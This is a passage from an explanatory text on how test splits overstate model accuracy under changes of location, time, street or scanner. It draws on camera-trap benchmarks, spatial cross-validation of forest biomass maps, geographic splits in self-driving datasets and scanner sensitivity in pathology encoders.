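In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) measured the effect of a change of location, using pictures from 20 cameras in the American Southwest. Ten cameras supplied the training data, nine supplied only test data, and one was for validation. At the ten training cameras, they trained on alternate days and tested on the days in between. Vegetation and wildlife change with the seasons, so alternating days kept seasonal change from being mistaken for an effect of location.

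They trained one classifier on whole pictures and another on pictures cropped to a box around the animal, leaving out empty pictures. They also tried taking the most confident answer from each burst. The table shows the share of wrong answers.

| Input | Familiar cameras | New cameras | Increase in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% | 115% |
| Cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% | 140% |
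| Whole picture, most confident in burst | 17.7% | 34.5% | 95% |
| Cropped, most confident in burst | 7.1% | 15.8% | 123% |

Cropping removed more than half of the errors at both familiar and new cameras. The difference between their error rates fell from 22 percentage points to 11, although the relative increase at new cameras became larger. The classifier trained on whole pictures had probably relied on the background, but the background can't have been the only problem, since the error rate still more than doubled at new cameras with cropped pictures. A crop still contains a little background, and a new camera may also photograph animals from a different angle or in different light. In the radar images, too, removing most of the background recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

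People drew the boxes in this experiment, so the cropped results assume that the animal has already been found. Detection generalises to new locations better than classification does. Beery and colleagues reported that generalisation to new locations was poor "especially for classification systems". Many projects now use a general detector to find the animal and a second model to classify the crop. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026), which describes models for British wildlife, cites a large comparison in which classifying crops instead of whole pictures improved the average score across species by about 25%.

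### The iWildCam benchmark

Nine test cameras are too few to show how much results vary between places. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) brings together ten datasets for testing models under changed conditions. One of them, iWildCam, is a larger camera-trap collection, with 203,029 pictures from 323 cameras in several countries and 182 possible labels, including "empty". The researchers randomly assigned 243 cameras to training, 32 to validation and 48 to the final test. They also set aside 8,154 pictures that the training cameras took on days not used for training, and kept each burst of pictures together in one part of the split.

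The main measure is macro F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for each species, so rare species count as much as common ones. The F1 score for a species is 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of the model's identifications of that species that are correct, and recall R is the share of that species' pictures that the model identifies correctly.

A standard network pretrained on ImageNet had a macro F1 of 47.0 at familiar cameras and 31.0 at new ones, on a scale of 0 to 100. Its accuracy fell much less, from 75.7% to 71.6%, because accuracy depends mostly on common labels such as "empty", which applies to about a third of the pictures. A team that reported only accuracy could therefore have missed most of the decline, which affected the rare species that conservationists most need to track.

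Results also differed between groups of new cameras. At the 32 validation cameras, the same network had an accuracy of 62.7% and a macro F1 of 37.4. The accuracy was lower than at the 48 test cameras, but the macro F1 was higher. Koh and colleagues attribute this partly to differences in the share of empty pictures and in which species were present. Testing at a few dozen new locations therefore gives only a rough estimate of how a network will perform at a few dozen others.

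The pictures from the new cameras might simply have been harder to classify. Koh and colleagues thought this unlikely to explain so large a gap, because they had assigned the cameras at random, but they recommended checking it by also training on some pictures from the test cameras. Yuan, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, later tested three versions of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, before training them on any iWildCam pictures. The versions had macro F1 scores of 8.8, 8.0 and 7.2 at the familiar cameras and 11.0, 7.3 and 6.2 at the new ones. Scores this low allow only a rough check, but they don't suggest that the new cameras' pictures were much harder.

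### Training methods meant to close the gap

Koh and colleagues tried several training methods that use the camera's identity to discourage a model from relying on it. CORAL penalises differences between cameras in the means and covariances of the network's internal features. IRM penalises features if the best way to predict the species from them differs between cameras. Group DRO concentrates training on the camera where the model does worst. They also tried giving every species equal weight, which does not involve the camera.

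| Training method | Macro F1, familiar cameras | Macro F1, new cameras | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 47.0 | 31.0 | 16.0 |
| CORAL | 43.5 | 32.8 | 10.7 |
| Equal weight for each species | 42.2 | 26.2 | 16.0 |
| Group DRO | 37.5 | 23.9 | 13.6 |
| IRM | 22.4 | 15.1 | 7.3 |

Only CORAL beat standard training at new cameras, and its gain of 1.8 points was not much larger than the variation between training runs. CORAL narrowed the gap mainly by doing worse at familiar cameras. IRM had the smallest gap and the worst scores in both columns, so the size of the gap is a poor target. Koh and colleagues suspect that IRM's penalty was badly estimated for cameras with few pictures. Half of the cameras had fewer than about 200 pictures.

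### Newer models

Larger pretrained models have raised scores at new cameras without closing the gap with familiar ones. When Yuan and colleagues trained one version of CLIP on iWildCam in the ordinary way, its macro F1 was 32.8 at familiar cameras and 22.3 at new ones. Their own method raised these scores to 51.7 and 39.3. It randomly alters the training pictures and penalises the model if its output on an altered picture is too far from the original CLIP's, with a second penalty if the model's answers differ between the altered and unaltered versions.

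*WildIng* (2026) also reports that models of this kind often perform poorly in new geographical locations, especially models that use only visual features. It proposes combining the image with text, using one model that connects images with language and another that works only with language.

Some systems now do well far from their training cameras. Fergus (2026), in *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure*, tested four freely available models on 31,131 pictures from Kenya, Namibia and Malawi. The best, DeepFaune-SSA, named the right species in 90.1% of them. It finds the animal with MegaDetector, a general detector, then classifies the cropped image with a large pretrained network adapted to 33 kinds of African animal. None of its training data came from the test collections. Two models that find and name animals in a single step, trained on the same regional data, scored 55.6%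 and 54.7%. They failed to find an animal in about a quarter of the pictures.

The fourth model, SpeciesNet, covers more than 2,000 labels worldwide and scored 53.0%. The score is low partly because SpeciesNet named a species in only 57% of the pictures and gave a broader label, such as the family, in most of the rest. When it named a species, it was right about 93% of the time. For a park that needs an alert for one particular species, the regional model would still be better.

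DeepFaune-SSA had a macro F1 of 0.995 on its validation pictures, which came from different sites than its training pictures. That score is not directly comparable with 90.1% accuracy, and the developers had used it to choose the final version of the model. But the result suggests that testing on held-out sites from the same collection can still overestimate how well a model will work in other countries.

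### Ranking models by their held-out scores

A score that is too high can still be useful if it ranks models correctly. A developer choosing the best of ten models does not need to know exactly how well it will do elsewhere. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained thousands of models of many kinds, tested each under familiar and new conditions, and plotted one score against the other. In many cases, the points lay close to a straight line. Scores were lower under new conditions, but models that did better under familiar conditions also did better under new ones.

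The line is straightest after a probit transformation, which replaces each accuracy with Φ⁻¹(accuracy), the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left. Miller and colleagues proved that a simple model of the data can produce such a line. It has two classes, each a round cloud of points in many dimensions. Under new conditions, the distance between the centres is multiplied by α, the spread of each cloud is multiplied by γ, and the centres also move in a random direction. For any classifier that draws a flat boundary, chosen without knowledge of that direction,

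Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy)

The error in this approximation shrinks as the number of dimensions grows. If α/γ is 0.7, one model's accuracy falls from 95% to about 87% and another's falls from 80% to about 72%, so the models' ranking stays the same.

The weather rule from the tank example breaks this pattern. Its accuracy falls from 95% to 50% while the outline rule's stays at 80%, so their order reverses. The proof covers changes in a random direction, whereas this change removes the cue that the weather rule depends on. Miller and colleagues likewise point out that the straight line can disappear if someone chooses the change to harm particular models.

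The relationship held for wildlife pictures, but more loosely than for most of the other datasets. The line accounted for 88% of the variation in transformed scores at new cameras among 66 networks pretrained on ImageNet, but only 54% among 63 networks trained from scratch. The figure was 98% or more for satellite pictures and several sets of everyday photographs. The pretrained networks also followed a different line from the others, so two networks of different kinds with the same score at familiar cameras would generally have different scores at new ones.

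The way the researchers split the pictures from familiar cameras mattered even more. An earlier version of iWildCam divided them at random, which put pictures from the same burst in both the training and test sets. When Miller and colleagues used that version, scores at familiar cameras were much less closely related to scores at new ones. The pretrained networks all scored similarly high at familiar cameras, but their scores at new cameras varied widely. The random split had therefore inflated the familiar-camera scores and left them of little use for choosing between models. The two experiments also differed in image size, training settings and the filtering of mislabelled pictures, though Miller and colleagues are confident that the split was the main cause. The newer version still has some near-duplicates, mostly empty pictures from the same camera at similar times of day.

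In Yuan and colleagues' results on the newer version, choosing a training method by its score at familiar cameras would have been a mistake for one of the three CLIP networks. The method with the highest believable score at familiar cameras (44.3) scored only 22.3 at new ones. (One competing method has a higher printed score at familiar cameras, but it must be a misprint, because it exceeds the maximum that the model's recall allows.) Yuan and colleagues' own method scored 41.7 at familiar cameras and 32.4 at new ones. For the other two networks, the method that did best at familiar cameras also did best at new ones.

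Under some conditions the relationship fails altogether. In Miller and colleagues' tests on tissue slides from different hospitals, models with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals ranged from about 50% to 95% at a new one. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed, partly by a proof for a simple linear classifier, that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can even make the relationship negative, so that models that score better on familiar data do worse elsewhere. Camera-trap labels are often noisy because some ecologists give every picture in a burst the same label, including pictures taken after the animal has left.

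Testing at the training cameras on days not used for training is therefore good enough to discard weak models, but not to choose between models with similar scores. A developer with hundreds of cameras can keep some out of training and use them to compare the best models.

### Cameras that stay in place

Scores at other locations may be irrelevant to a project with no plans to add cameras, such as a reserve with 50 permanent ones. Kapoor and Narayanan make an exception for such cases, where the model will be used on data with the same ties to the training set as the test data. At a permanent camera, the background can even be useful evidence, because the model can learn from it which animals usually pass by.

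The objection is right about where to test, but it doesn't justify a random split. The reserve will use its model on pictures it hasn't taken yet, and none of those will share a burst with a training picture. They may also come from a different season, with different vegetation and animals. The reserve therefore needs to train on earlier pictures and test on later ones.

Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, tested species recognition over time at 546 cameras, each with more than 1,000 pictures over at least six months. They divided each camera's pictures into 30-day periods, merging periods that had too few. After each period, they updated a model on all the labelled pictures so far and tested it on the next period. They cropped the pictures but left in some of the surroundings, and gave the model a list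 of the species that might appear. Their score is accuracy averaged across species, then over all periods.

The mix of species could change a lot from one period to the next. Jeon and colleagues measured this by adding up how much each species' share of the pictures changed between consecutive periods, then averaging the totals. The average is 0 if the mix never changes and 2 if consecutive periods never have a species in common. It was 0.12 at one of their example cameras and 0.77 at another. At the second camera, an average of about 39% of one period's pictures would have to show a different species to match the next period's mix.

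Jeon and colleagues started with BioCLIP 2, a version of CLIP trained on pictures of living things. Without further training, it scored above 90% at 161 cameras but between 50% and 80% at 162 others. They chose 20 cameras with a wide range of scores and compared ways of adapting the model to each camera.

| Model | Average score at 20 cameras |
|---|---|
| BioCLIP 2 without further training | 75.8% |
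| Ordinary training on all earlier periods | 53.2% |
| Improved training on all earlier periods | 82.2% |
| Improved training on pictures from every period | 90.4% |

Ordinary training on a camera's own past made the model worse at all 20 cameras. Change over time was only part of the reason, because a model trained the same way on pictures from every period still did worse than the untouched BioCLIP 2 at 214 of the 546 cameras. At a typical camera, the two most common species make up about 71% of the pictures, so the training data has few examples of the others. The improved method corrects for this imbalance and adjusts only a small set of added weights. It beat the untouched model at 15 of the 20 cameras.

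The last row of the table corresponds to a random split of a camera's whole archive, because the training and test pictures come from the same periods. A reserve that tested its model this way would expect 90.4% but get 82.2% in use. Change at the location explains only part of the 8-point difference, because the model in the last row also had more training pictures than the others had in the early periods.

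Regular updates seem to help, though not every time. At eight cameras with more than a year of pictures, Jeon and colleagues stopped updating the model at different points and tested it on the periods that followed. It scored 76.2% with no updates, 73.1% when they stopped after a quarter of the periods, 77.8% after half and 82.7% after three quarters. These figures are only roughly comparable, because stopping later leaves fewer periods for testing. The researchers also tried two simple methods of predicting whether the next update would help, one based on the model's confidence and the other on its image features. Both did about as well as guessing.

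## Maps of forests and roads tested near their training points

A test can separate wildlife cameras that supplied training pictures from those that didn't, but maps have no such clear boundary. A test location may be 1 km or 500 km from the nearest training location, and a model's accuracy can depend heavily on that distance.

### Spatial autocorrelation

Nearby places tend to be alike, which statisticians call spatial autocorrelation. Suppose two forest plots 1 km apart have the same soil and climate and look almost identical in a satellite image. They probably contain similar amounts of wood. If the training data include the first plot, with 300 tonnes of wood per hectare, a model can predict the second by copying the value from the training plot with the most similar soil, climate and image. The prediction will usually be about right, even if the model has learned nothing about how soil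 or climate affects trees.

Researchers often score such predictions by R². One version is the squared correlation between predicted and measured values, which is 0 for useless predictions and 1 for perfect ones. If ρ(h) is the correlation between plots h km apart, a model that copies its answer from a plot h km away has an R² of ρ(h)². If the correlation fell from 0.7 at 1 km to 0.2 at 50 km, R² would fall from 0.49 to 0.04.

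To see how far the likeness extends, researchers draw a variogram, which shows half the average squared difference between plots at each distance. If σ² is the variance of the values over the whole area, then

γ(h) = σ² · (1 − ρ(h))

The curve rises with distance and levels off at the "range", where knowing one plot no longer helps to predict another.

A random split puts neighbouring plots in both the training and test sets, so the test set is not independent of the training data. The test set may also be unrepresentative of the map, because if the plots lie in a few dense clusters, every test plot is close to a training plot while most of the map is far from any.

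### Forest biomass in central Africa

Ecologists map forest biomass, the weight of the living trees above ground, to estimate how much carbon forests store. Two widely used maps of tropical forests showed opposite regional patterns in central Africa, although the models behind both had good validation scores. Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, suspected that the scores were misleading and repeated the usual procedure with better data.

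The data came from the inventories of 113 logging concessions in five countries, with 11.8 million trees in more than 190,000 plots. The researchers averaged the plots within 1 km squares and kept the 28,225 squares of undisturbed forest that had enough plots. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, then predicted biomass from nine satellite variables and 27 variables describing climate, terrain and soil.

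In ten-fold cross-validation with random folds, the model had an R² of 0.53 and a typical error of 56.5 tonnes per hectare, 19% of the average biomass. Ploton and colleagues then grouped the squares by location into 44 clusters, each up to 150 km across, and held out one cluster at a time. R² fell to 0.14 and the error rose to 77.5 tonnes. Always guessing the training average gave an error of 82 tonnes. The model's error was 31% lower than that in the random test, but only about 5% lower in the spatial one.

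They also tested the model on single squares after removing all training squares within a chosen distance. With nothing removed, R² was 0.50. It fell to about 0.15 when the nearest training square was 50 km away, and to practically zero beyond 100 km. This fits the variogram, in which biomass was correlated up to about 120 km.

A second model, a condition-only baseline with location as the condition, received only each square's coordinates and did about as well as the full model at every distance. In a reverse test, the satellite and environmental variables predicted a square's coordinates with a typical error of about 25 km, so the full model could have used them mainly to infer a square's location. Ploton and colleagues found a similar pattern in a published global map of nematode worms. The map's makers had reported an R² of 0.86 using 73 predictors, and coordinates alone gave 0.80.

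The full model's failure at 100 km shows that whatever it had learned was of little use far from the plots, although equal scores do not prove that the two models worked in the same way. The failure is also to be expected on physical grounds, because satellite sensors of this kind stop responding to extra biomass at around 100 tonnes per hectare, and these forests averaged 296. Ploton and colleagues used ten-year averages of the satellite data, and accept that other ways of processing the images might work better.

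Modellers often check a model's errors for spatial patterns, but that would not have revealed the problem here. The errors from random cross-validation had no spatial pattern because the model's predictions already included it.

### Block and buffer cross-validation

The 44 clusters are an example of block cross-validation, a grouped split in which the groups are areas of land. Roberts, Bahn and colleagues (2017), in *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure*, set out the procedure in five steps:

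1. Measure how far autocorrelation extends in the raw data, since an overfitted model can hide it in the errors.
2. Decide what the model will have to predict, such as gaps between existing plots, a new region, or conditions outside those in the data.
3. Divide the area into blocks to suit that purpose. For predictions in new places, the blocks should be at least as wide as the autocorrelation range, and preferably much wider, because plots on either side of a boundary are still neighbours.
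4. Assign the blocks to folds and cross-validate as usual. Each fold should contain a variety of environments unless the aim is to test the model on unfamiliar ones.
5. Train a final model on all the data and report the error from step 4, which should be slightly too high for a model with more training data. Alternatively, keep the models from all the folds and average their predictions.

Buffered cross-validation holds out a single point and removes every training point within a fixed radius of it. The modeller trains on the rest, predicts the held-out point, and repeats this for other points. A radius equal to the autocorrelation range is usually enough. The method controls the distance between test and training points exactly and wastes less data than block cross-validation, but it requires a new model for every test point.

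Roberts and colleagues tried these methods on 100 artificial landscapes, where they could measure a model's true error by applying it to the other 99. Random cross-validation underestimated this error, while blocks and buffers came much closer to it. The researchers also used real tracking data from 43 elk to show how to find the right kind of group. Holding out whole animals lowered a habitat model's score. Also keeping animals with overlapping home ranges in the same fold lowered it no further, so grouping by individual animal was enough.

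They also warned that blocks can make a test too hard. If one block contains all the mountains, holding it out leaves the model with no mountain data, although the final model will have some. The measured error will then be higher than the final map's error.

### The case against spatial cross-validation

Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, turned this warning into a general objection. They start from the definition of a map's accuracy. If a map has N cells, with true value zᵢ and predicted value ẑᵢ in cell i, its root mean squared error is

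RMSE = √( (1/N) · Σ (ẑᵢ − zᵢ)² )

Nobody can measure every cell of a map, but surveyors can estimate its average error from a probability sample, in which every cell has a known chance of selection greater than zero. They measure the chosen cells on the ground and average the map's errors there, giving more weight to cells that were less likely to be chosen.

Testing a map on randomly drawn cells works despite spatial autocorrelation because the independence comes from the random draw. Similarly, neighbours often share political views, but an opinion poll of randomly chosen voters still gives an unbiased estimate of the average. Some test cells will be close to training plots, as they should be if much of the map is too. The held-out guarantee applies because the surveyor samples from the area where people will use the map.

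To compare the methods, Wadoux and colleagues took an existing biomass map of a 928 km by 1,642 km part of the Amazon and treated it as the truth. They drew 500 training cells, trained a random forest on 28 environmental variables, and calculated its real error over the whole area. They then estimated that error by random, block and buffered cross-validation, and from a separate random sample of 500 cells. They did this 500 times for each of three layouts of the training cells: a regular grid, random points, and clusters.

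The separate random sample gave unbiased estimates for every layout. Random cross-validation was nearly unbiased for the grid and the random points but too optimistic for the clustered points. Both spatial methods were too pessimistic for all three layouts, and the buffered method was severely so.

The distances explain much of this. A grid of 500 points over that area has a spacing of about 55 km, so apart from the edges, no cell is more than about 39 km from a training point. Wadoux and colleagues followed Ploton's group in making the buffer radius slightly larger than the autocorrelation range, and set it at 350 km. The buffered test therefore measured accuracy at about nine times the 39 km maximum, after removing up to a quarter of the training area.

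Wadoux and colleagues' result doesn't contradict that of Roberts and colleagues, because the two groups measured different true errors. Roberts and colleagues measured the error on new landscapes, while Wadoux and colleagues measured the error within the landscape that supplied the training data. A method that estimates one of these well will often estimate the other poorly.

The objection doesn't justify the R² of 0.53 in central Africa. The logging inventories form dense clusters with large gaps between them, a layout for which Wadoux and colleagues also found random cross-validation too optimistic. But 0.14 isn't the accuracy of the whole map either. More usefully, Ploton's group estimated an expected R² for each map square from its distance to the nearest inventory. This is fairly high beside the inventories and close to zero in the largest gaps. They had also discarded test squares whose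 soil, climate or satellite values fell outside the range of the remaining training data. That removes the most obvious cases of testing the model on conditions absent from its training data, though unfamiliar combinations of familiar values could remain.

Wadoux and colleagues are right that a probability sample is the best test of a finished map. Its main drawback is that surveyors would have to reach randomly chosen places in remote forest, which Wadoux and colleagues accept is not always feasible. A sample of the mapped area also can't measure how well the model would work in another region.

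### Matching the distances on the map

Later work has looked for a method that suits both kinds of layout. All four members of Wadoux's group contributed to *Dealing with clustered samples for assessing map accuracy by cross-validation* (de Bruin, Brus and colleagues, 2022). In *Machine learning-based global maps of ecological variables*, Meyer and Pebesma (2022) asked whether anyone can assess the quality of a global map, either as a whole or at a particular place.

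Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, argue that test points should be as hard to predict as the places on the map, and need not be independent of the training points. Distance is a rough measure of this difficulty, so the method finds the distance from each map cell to its nearest training point. It then chooses folds so that the distances from test points to their nearest training points have a similar distribution. The result resembles random cross-validation when the training points are evenly spread and block cross-validation when they are clustered.

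Linnenbrink and colleagues measured the mismatch between two sets of distances with the Wasserstein statistic, the average amount by which the distances in one set must change to turn it into the other. They reran the Amazon simulation with four layouts of training points: random, random with some areas left out, clustered, and confined to a separate region. Distance matching gave reliable estimates for the first three. For the fourth, every kind of cross-validation was too optimistic, because the area being mapped had conditions that no split of the training data could reproduce.

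Another approach keeps the same cross-validation folds but weights the test errors to match the area being mapped. *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction* (2026) calls this target-weighted cross-validation. Suppose a model's average error is 20 tonnes near training plots and 40 tonnes far from them. If 90% of the test points are near the plots, the unweighted average error is 22 tonnes. If only half of the map is near them, weighting the two groups equally gives a better estimate of 30 tonnes. Weighting can't help if none of the test points are far from the training plots.

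Linnenbrink and colleagues recommend marking an "area of applicability" that excludes places unlike anything in the training data. The modeller measures how much each map cell differs from the training data in soil, climate and other predictors. A cell is outside the area if it differs more than the test points did during cross-validation, and the score does not apply to it. In the simulation, estimates were closer to the truth when the researchers counted only cells inside the area. Random cross-validation gives a high score that applies only to a small area, because its test points are very similar to the training points.

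The methods therefore answer different questions.

| Method | Question |
|---|---|
| Probability sample of the mapped area | How accurate is this map on average? |
| Random cross-validation | How accurate is the model at places as close to training points as those points are to each other? |
| Block cross-validation | How accurate is it in a block-sized area without training points? |
| Buffered cross-validation | How does accuracy change with distance from the nearest training point? |
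| Distance matching or weighting | Without a probability sample, roughly how accurate is the map on average? |
| Area of applicability | Where on the map does the cross-validation score apply? |

### Training and test drives on the same streets

A self-driving car can load a stored map of the road or draw one from what its sensors detect as it drives. The second method, called online mapping, is meant for roads with no stored map or an outdated one. A model uses camera images to draw the lane dividers, road edges and pedestrian crossings around the car.

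*Localization Is All You Evaluate* (Lilja et al., 2023) examined the two main datasets for road mapping. Each has 1,000 short drives, but nuScenes covers only about 5 km² of Boston and Singapore, and Argoverse 2 about 17 km² of six US cities. The makers assigned separate drives to training and testing, a split designed mainly for testing the detection of other vehicles. Because the cars often drove the same streets again, 85.5% of nuScenes test samples and 41.9% of Argoverse 2 test samples were less than 5 metres from a training sample.

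Lilja and colleagues instead divided both datasets by location, so that each part had a mix of neighbourhoods from every city. The overlap fell to 1.1% for nuScenes and zero for Argoverse 2. They scored the models by mean average precision on a scale of 0 to 100, counting a predicted line as correct if it fell within a set distance of the real one (0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres in turn).

| MapTRv2, a leading model | nuScenes | Argoverse 2 |
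|---|---|---|
| Original split | 72.7 | 65.3 |
| New streets in the same cities | 26.2 | 55.2 |
| New cities or districts | 21.4 | 45.5 |

The original nuScenes split also overstated the benefit of extra training frames. When Lilja and colleagues trained MapTRv2 on four times as many frames from the same drives, its score rose by up to 24.9 points on the original split, but by no more than 0.7 on the new streets. The models' ranking stayed largely the same, but some design choices that had seemed to help, such as training the model to estimate depth as well, made little difference on the new streets.

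The models also drew roads the cameras could not see, including a side road hidden from every camera. This suggests that they matched the scene to a place in the training data and reproduced its layout. A model can sometimes infer a hidden line from the width of the road, as Lilja and colleagues note, so single examples are weak evidence of memorisation.

The two splits have different test sets, so the new test streets might have been harder. *AerialFusionMapNet* (2026), which combines car cameras with aerial images, provides a check. The model scored 84.4 on the original nuScenes split and 54.7 on a geographic one. It scored about as low, 54.0, on the samples in the original test data that lay outside the area covered by training drives.

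Streets that are new to a model can still have layouts like those in its training data. *Failure Modes for Deep Learning-Based Online Mapping* (2026) measures overfitting to locations and to road shapes separately. For MapTRv2 on nuScenes, the score for overfitting to road shapes was 21% under the original split and between 9% and 14% under two geographic splits, so separating the streets reduced this kind of overfitting but did not remove it.

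### Planning a route on familiar streets

Online mapping might be a special case, because the model's task is to predict the street layout itself. In *Don't Test Where You Trained*, Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) asked whether familiar streets also raise the scores of models that plan where to drive. In NAVSIMv1, the standard benchmark for such models, 89.6% of test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene. The benchmark scores planned paths out of 100, with lower scores for those that leave the road, come too close to other objects or make little progress.

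Poh and colleagues made a geographic split and trained each model twice, once on the original split and once on the new one. They compared the two versions of each model first on their own test sets, and then on the same 7,941 scenes, which were in neither training set. The original training set often included the streets in those scenes, recorded on other drives.

| Model | Original split, own test | Geographic split, own test | Original split, same scenes | Geographic split, same scenes |
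|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 87.7 | 85.6 | 87.5 | 81.4 |
| Latent TransFuser | 80.7 | 80.4 | 81.0 | 77.2 |
| DrivoR | 93.1 | 91.7 | 93.2 | 89.7 |
| Ego-MLP (no cameras) | 64.9 | 67.2 | 64.3 | 62.8 |

On their own test sets, the models seem to lose little, and Latent TransFuser almost nothing. The geographic test set was probably easier, since Ego-MLP scored higher on it. Ego-MLP's only input is the car's motion, so it can't recognise a street. On the same scenes, the three models that use cameras lost between 3.4 and 6.1 points, and Ego-MLP lost 1.5.

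Nearly all of the loss came from streets where an original training drive had passed within 5 metres in the same direction. DiffusionDrive's two versions differed by 6.9 points there and by 0.7 elsewhere. The version trained on the original split also mapped road surface hidden from its sensors about as accurately as visible road surface, while the version trained on the geographic split was clearly less accurate on the hidden parts.

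Löwens and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion. They removed Pittsburgh from DrivoR's training data and found no drop on a harder benchmark, part of which uses computer-generated views from positions where the recording car never drove. When Poh and colleagues removed Pittsburgh and tested on recorded scenes, DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser each lost about 11 points there and less than one point in other cities. This does not settle the disagreement, because Poh and colleagues used different models as well as different scenes, and did not test whether the advantage remains in generated views. Removing a whole city also removes its typical road layouts, and even Ego-MLP lost 3.3 points in Pittsburgh. The comparison by street is therefore better evidence of memorisation, though it applies only to recorded scenes.

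### How current benchmarks split their data

Geographic splits have become common in online mapping but have not replaced the original ones. In late 2025, *Polymap* (2025) reported that most methods still used the original nuScenes split. *MapLightning* (2026) uses the geographic split by Lilja and colleagues as its default, while *ReSMap* (2026) reports results on both kinds. *MapLightning* keeps the original split for detecting vehicles and other objects because, unlike road markings, they move between drives. That is reasonable, although a detector might still benefit from having seen the background in training.

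New datasets can avoid the problem from the start. *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026) introduced KITScenes, a dataset that keeps test drives at least 50 metres from all other drives, and training and validation drives at least 40 metres apart. Its makers also withhold the maps of the test streets so that developers can't train or tune their models on them.

### Separating weather from place

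When Lilja and colleagues split nuScenes by location, they kept the same proportions of clear and rainy weather, and of day and night, in the training, validation and test sets. A change in the weather therefore cannot explain the fall from 72.7 to 26.2. The lower score is for new streets in familiar weather, so it does not measure performance in unfamiliar weather. Argoverse 2 has no records of weather or time of day, so it is hard to check whether its split is balanced.

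*Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (Mallak and Maalouf, 2026) tested driving models in VISTA, a simulator that creates realistic views from recorded drives and lets the model steer. In the main experiments, the researchers trained models on rural roads on dry summer days with other cars present, then changed one condition at a time. Moving from rural to urban roads lowered performance by about 31%, as did moving from day to night. Replacing cars with animals lowered it by about 10%, and moderate rain by about 7%.

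Rain therefore mattered much less than darkness or a change of surroundings, but snow could be much worse. *See Less, Drive Better* (2026) used a similar design and reported that a model without pretrained image features succeeded 15% of the time in winter snow with animals on the road. The paper's own method, which uses such features, succeeded 99% of the time. The effects of different conditions also don't simply add up. On urban summer roads by day, the model without pretrained features succeeded more often in rain (69%) than in dry weather (55%).

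These tests compare types of road, so they don't measure how much a model gains from memorising a particular street. VISTA also relies on recorded drives, and rainy and dry recordings may come from different roads, so the effect of rain may include some effect of place. A cleaner test would record the same streets in several kinds of weather, then hold out streets and weather separately and together.

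## Brain scans and tissue slides read by pretrained models

Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large pretrained network that they adapt to each task. Such a model is trained on images from many scanners and hospitals, so it might have learned to ignore the differences between them. The radar results give reason to doubt this, since the network pretrained on radar images was better than an ordinary one at identifying a vehicle from the ground around it. Researchers can test the idea further with medical images by scanning the same tissue on several machines or comparing a pretrained model with an untrained copy.

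### Frozen encoders, embeddings and probes

An encoder is the part of a network that turns an image into a list of numbers, usually a few hundred to a few thousand, called an embedding. Developers often freeze the encoder, leaving its weights unchanged, and train only a small classifier on the embeddings. This takes much less data and computing power than retraining the whole network.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on embeddings to find out what information the embeddings contain. To test for scanner information, they label each embedding with the scanner that produced the image, train the probe on some of the embeddings and test it on the rest. If the probe predicts the scanner correctly, the embeddings contain scanner information. A classifier trained on the same embeddings to diagnose a disease may or may not use that information.

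### The same tissue on several scanners

Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of dyed tissue, and many hospitals now scan these slices so that software can read them too. Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025), in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, scanned 323 specimens on six commercial scanners, and scanned each specimen again at a lower magnification on one of the six. Since every specimen went through every scanner, differences between the scanners' images can't come from the patients.

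Carloni and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether a lung tumour had a mutation in the EGFR gene. They cut each slide image into patches, passed the patches through a frozen encoder and averaged the embeddings. They did this with five well-known tissue encoders, training on 1,144 slides from two public collections and testing on 224 of their own specimens. In two-dimensional maps of the embeddings, slides grouped by scanner instead of by specimen for four of the five encoders. The fifth, UNI, looked unaffected on the map, but predictions made with it varied between scanners about as much as those made with the others.

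To measure this variation, the researchers divided the standard deviation of each specimen's six outputs by the absolute value of their mean, then averaged the results over all specimens. The table shows this average with and without their proposed correction.

| Encoder | AUC | AUC, corrected | Variation | Variation, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon | 0.738 | 0.768 | 0.389 | 0.121 |
| UNI | 0.733 | 0.744 | 0.401 | 0.318 |
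| Virchow | 0.744 | 0.758 | 0.443 | 0.206 |
| Gigapath | 0.736 | 0.770 | 0.450 | 0.414 |
| H-Optimus-0 | 0.821 | 0.835 | 0.324 | 0.215 |

It is hard to say what a variation as large as 0.4 would mean for patients. The outputs are raw scores that can be positive or negative, so a borderline specimen with a mean near zero can have a very large ratio. A count of how often the predicted answer changed between scanners would be easier to interpret.

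The correction, ScanGen, places a small network after the frozen encoder and trains it with an extra penalty:

(1 − α) · d(same specimen, two scanners)² + α · max(0, r − d(two specimens, same scanner))²

Here d is the cosine distance between two embeddings, which is 0 when they point in the same direction. The first term pulls scans of the same specimen together. The second pushes apart different specimens from the same scanner until they are a distance r from each other, which stops the network from giving every slide the same embedding. With 54 training specimens, the correction reduced variation by 8% to 69% and slightly raised every AUC.

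These results come from the same six scanners that supplied the training pairs. When Carloni and colleagues trained the correction on only three scanners, variation across all six fell by 27%. The reduction also depended on which scanners they chose, and the least successful combinations often included two similar models from the same manufacturer. A laboratory with an unfamiliar scanner would therefore probably benefit less than the table shows.

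Hospitals also cut and dye tissue differently. In 2021, Howard and colleagues showed that networks could identify which hospital had supplied a slide in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public collection, even after standard colour correction. Models that predicted mutations, tumour stage or survival scored too high when the same hospitals supplied both training and test slides.

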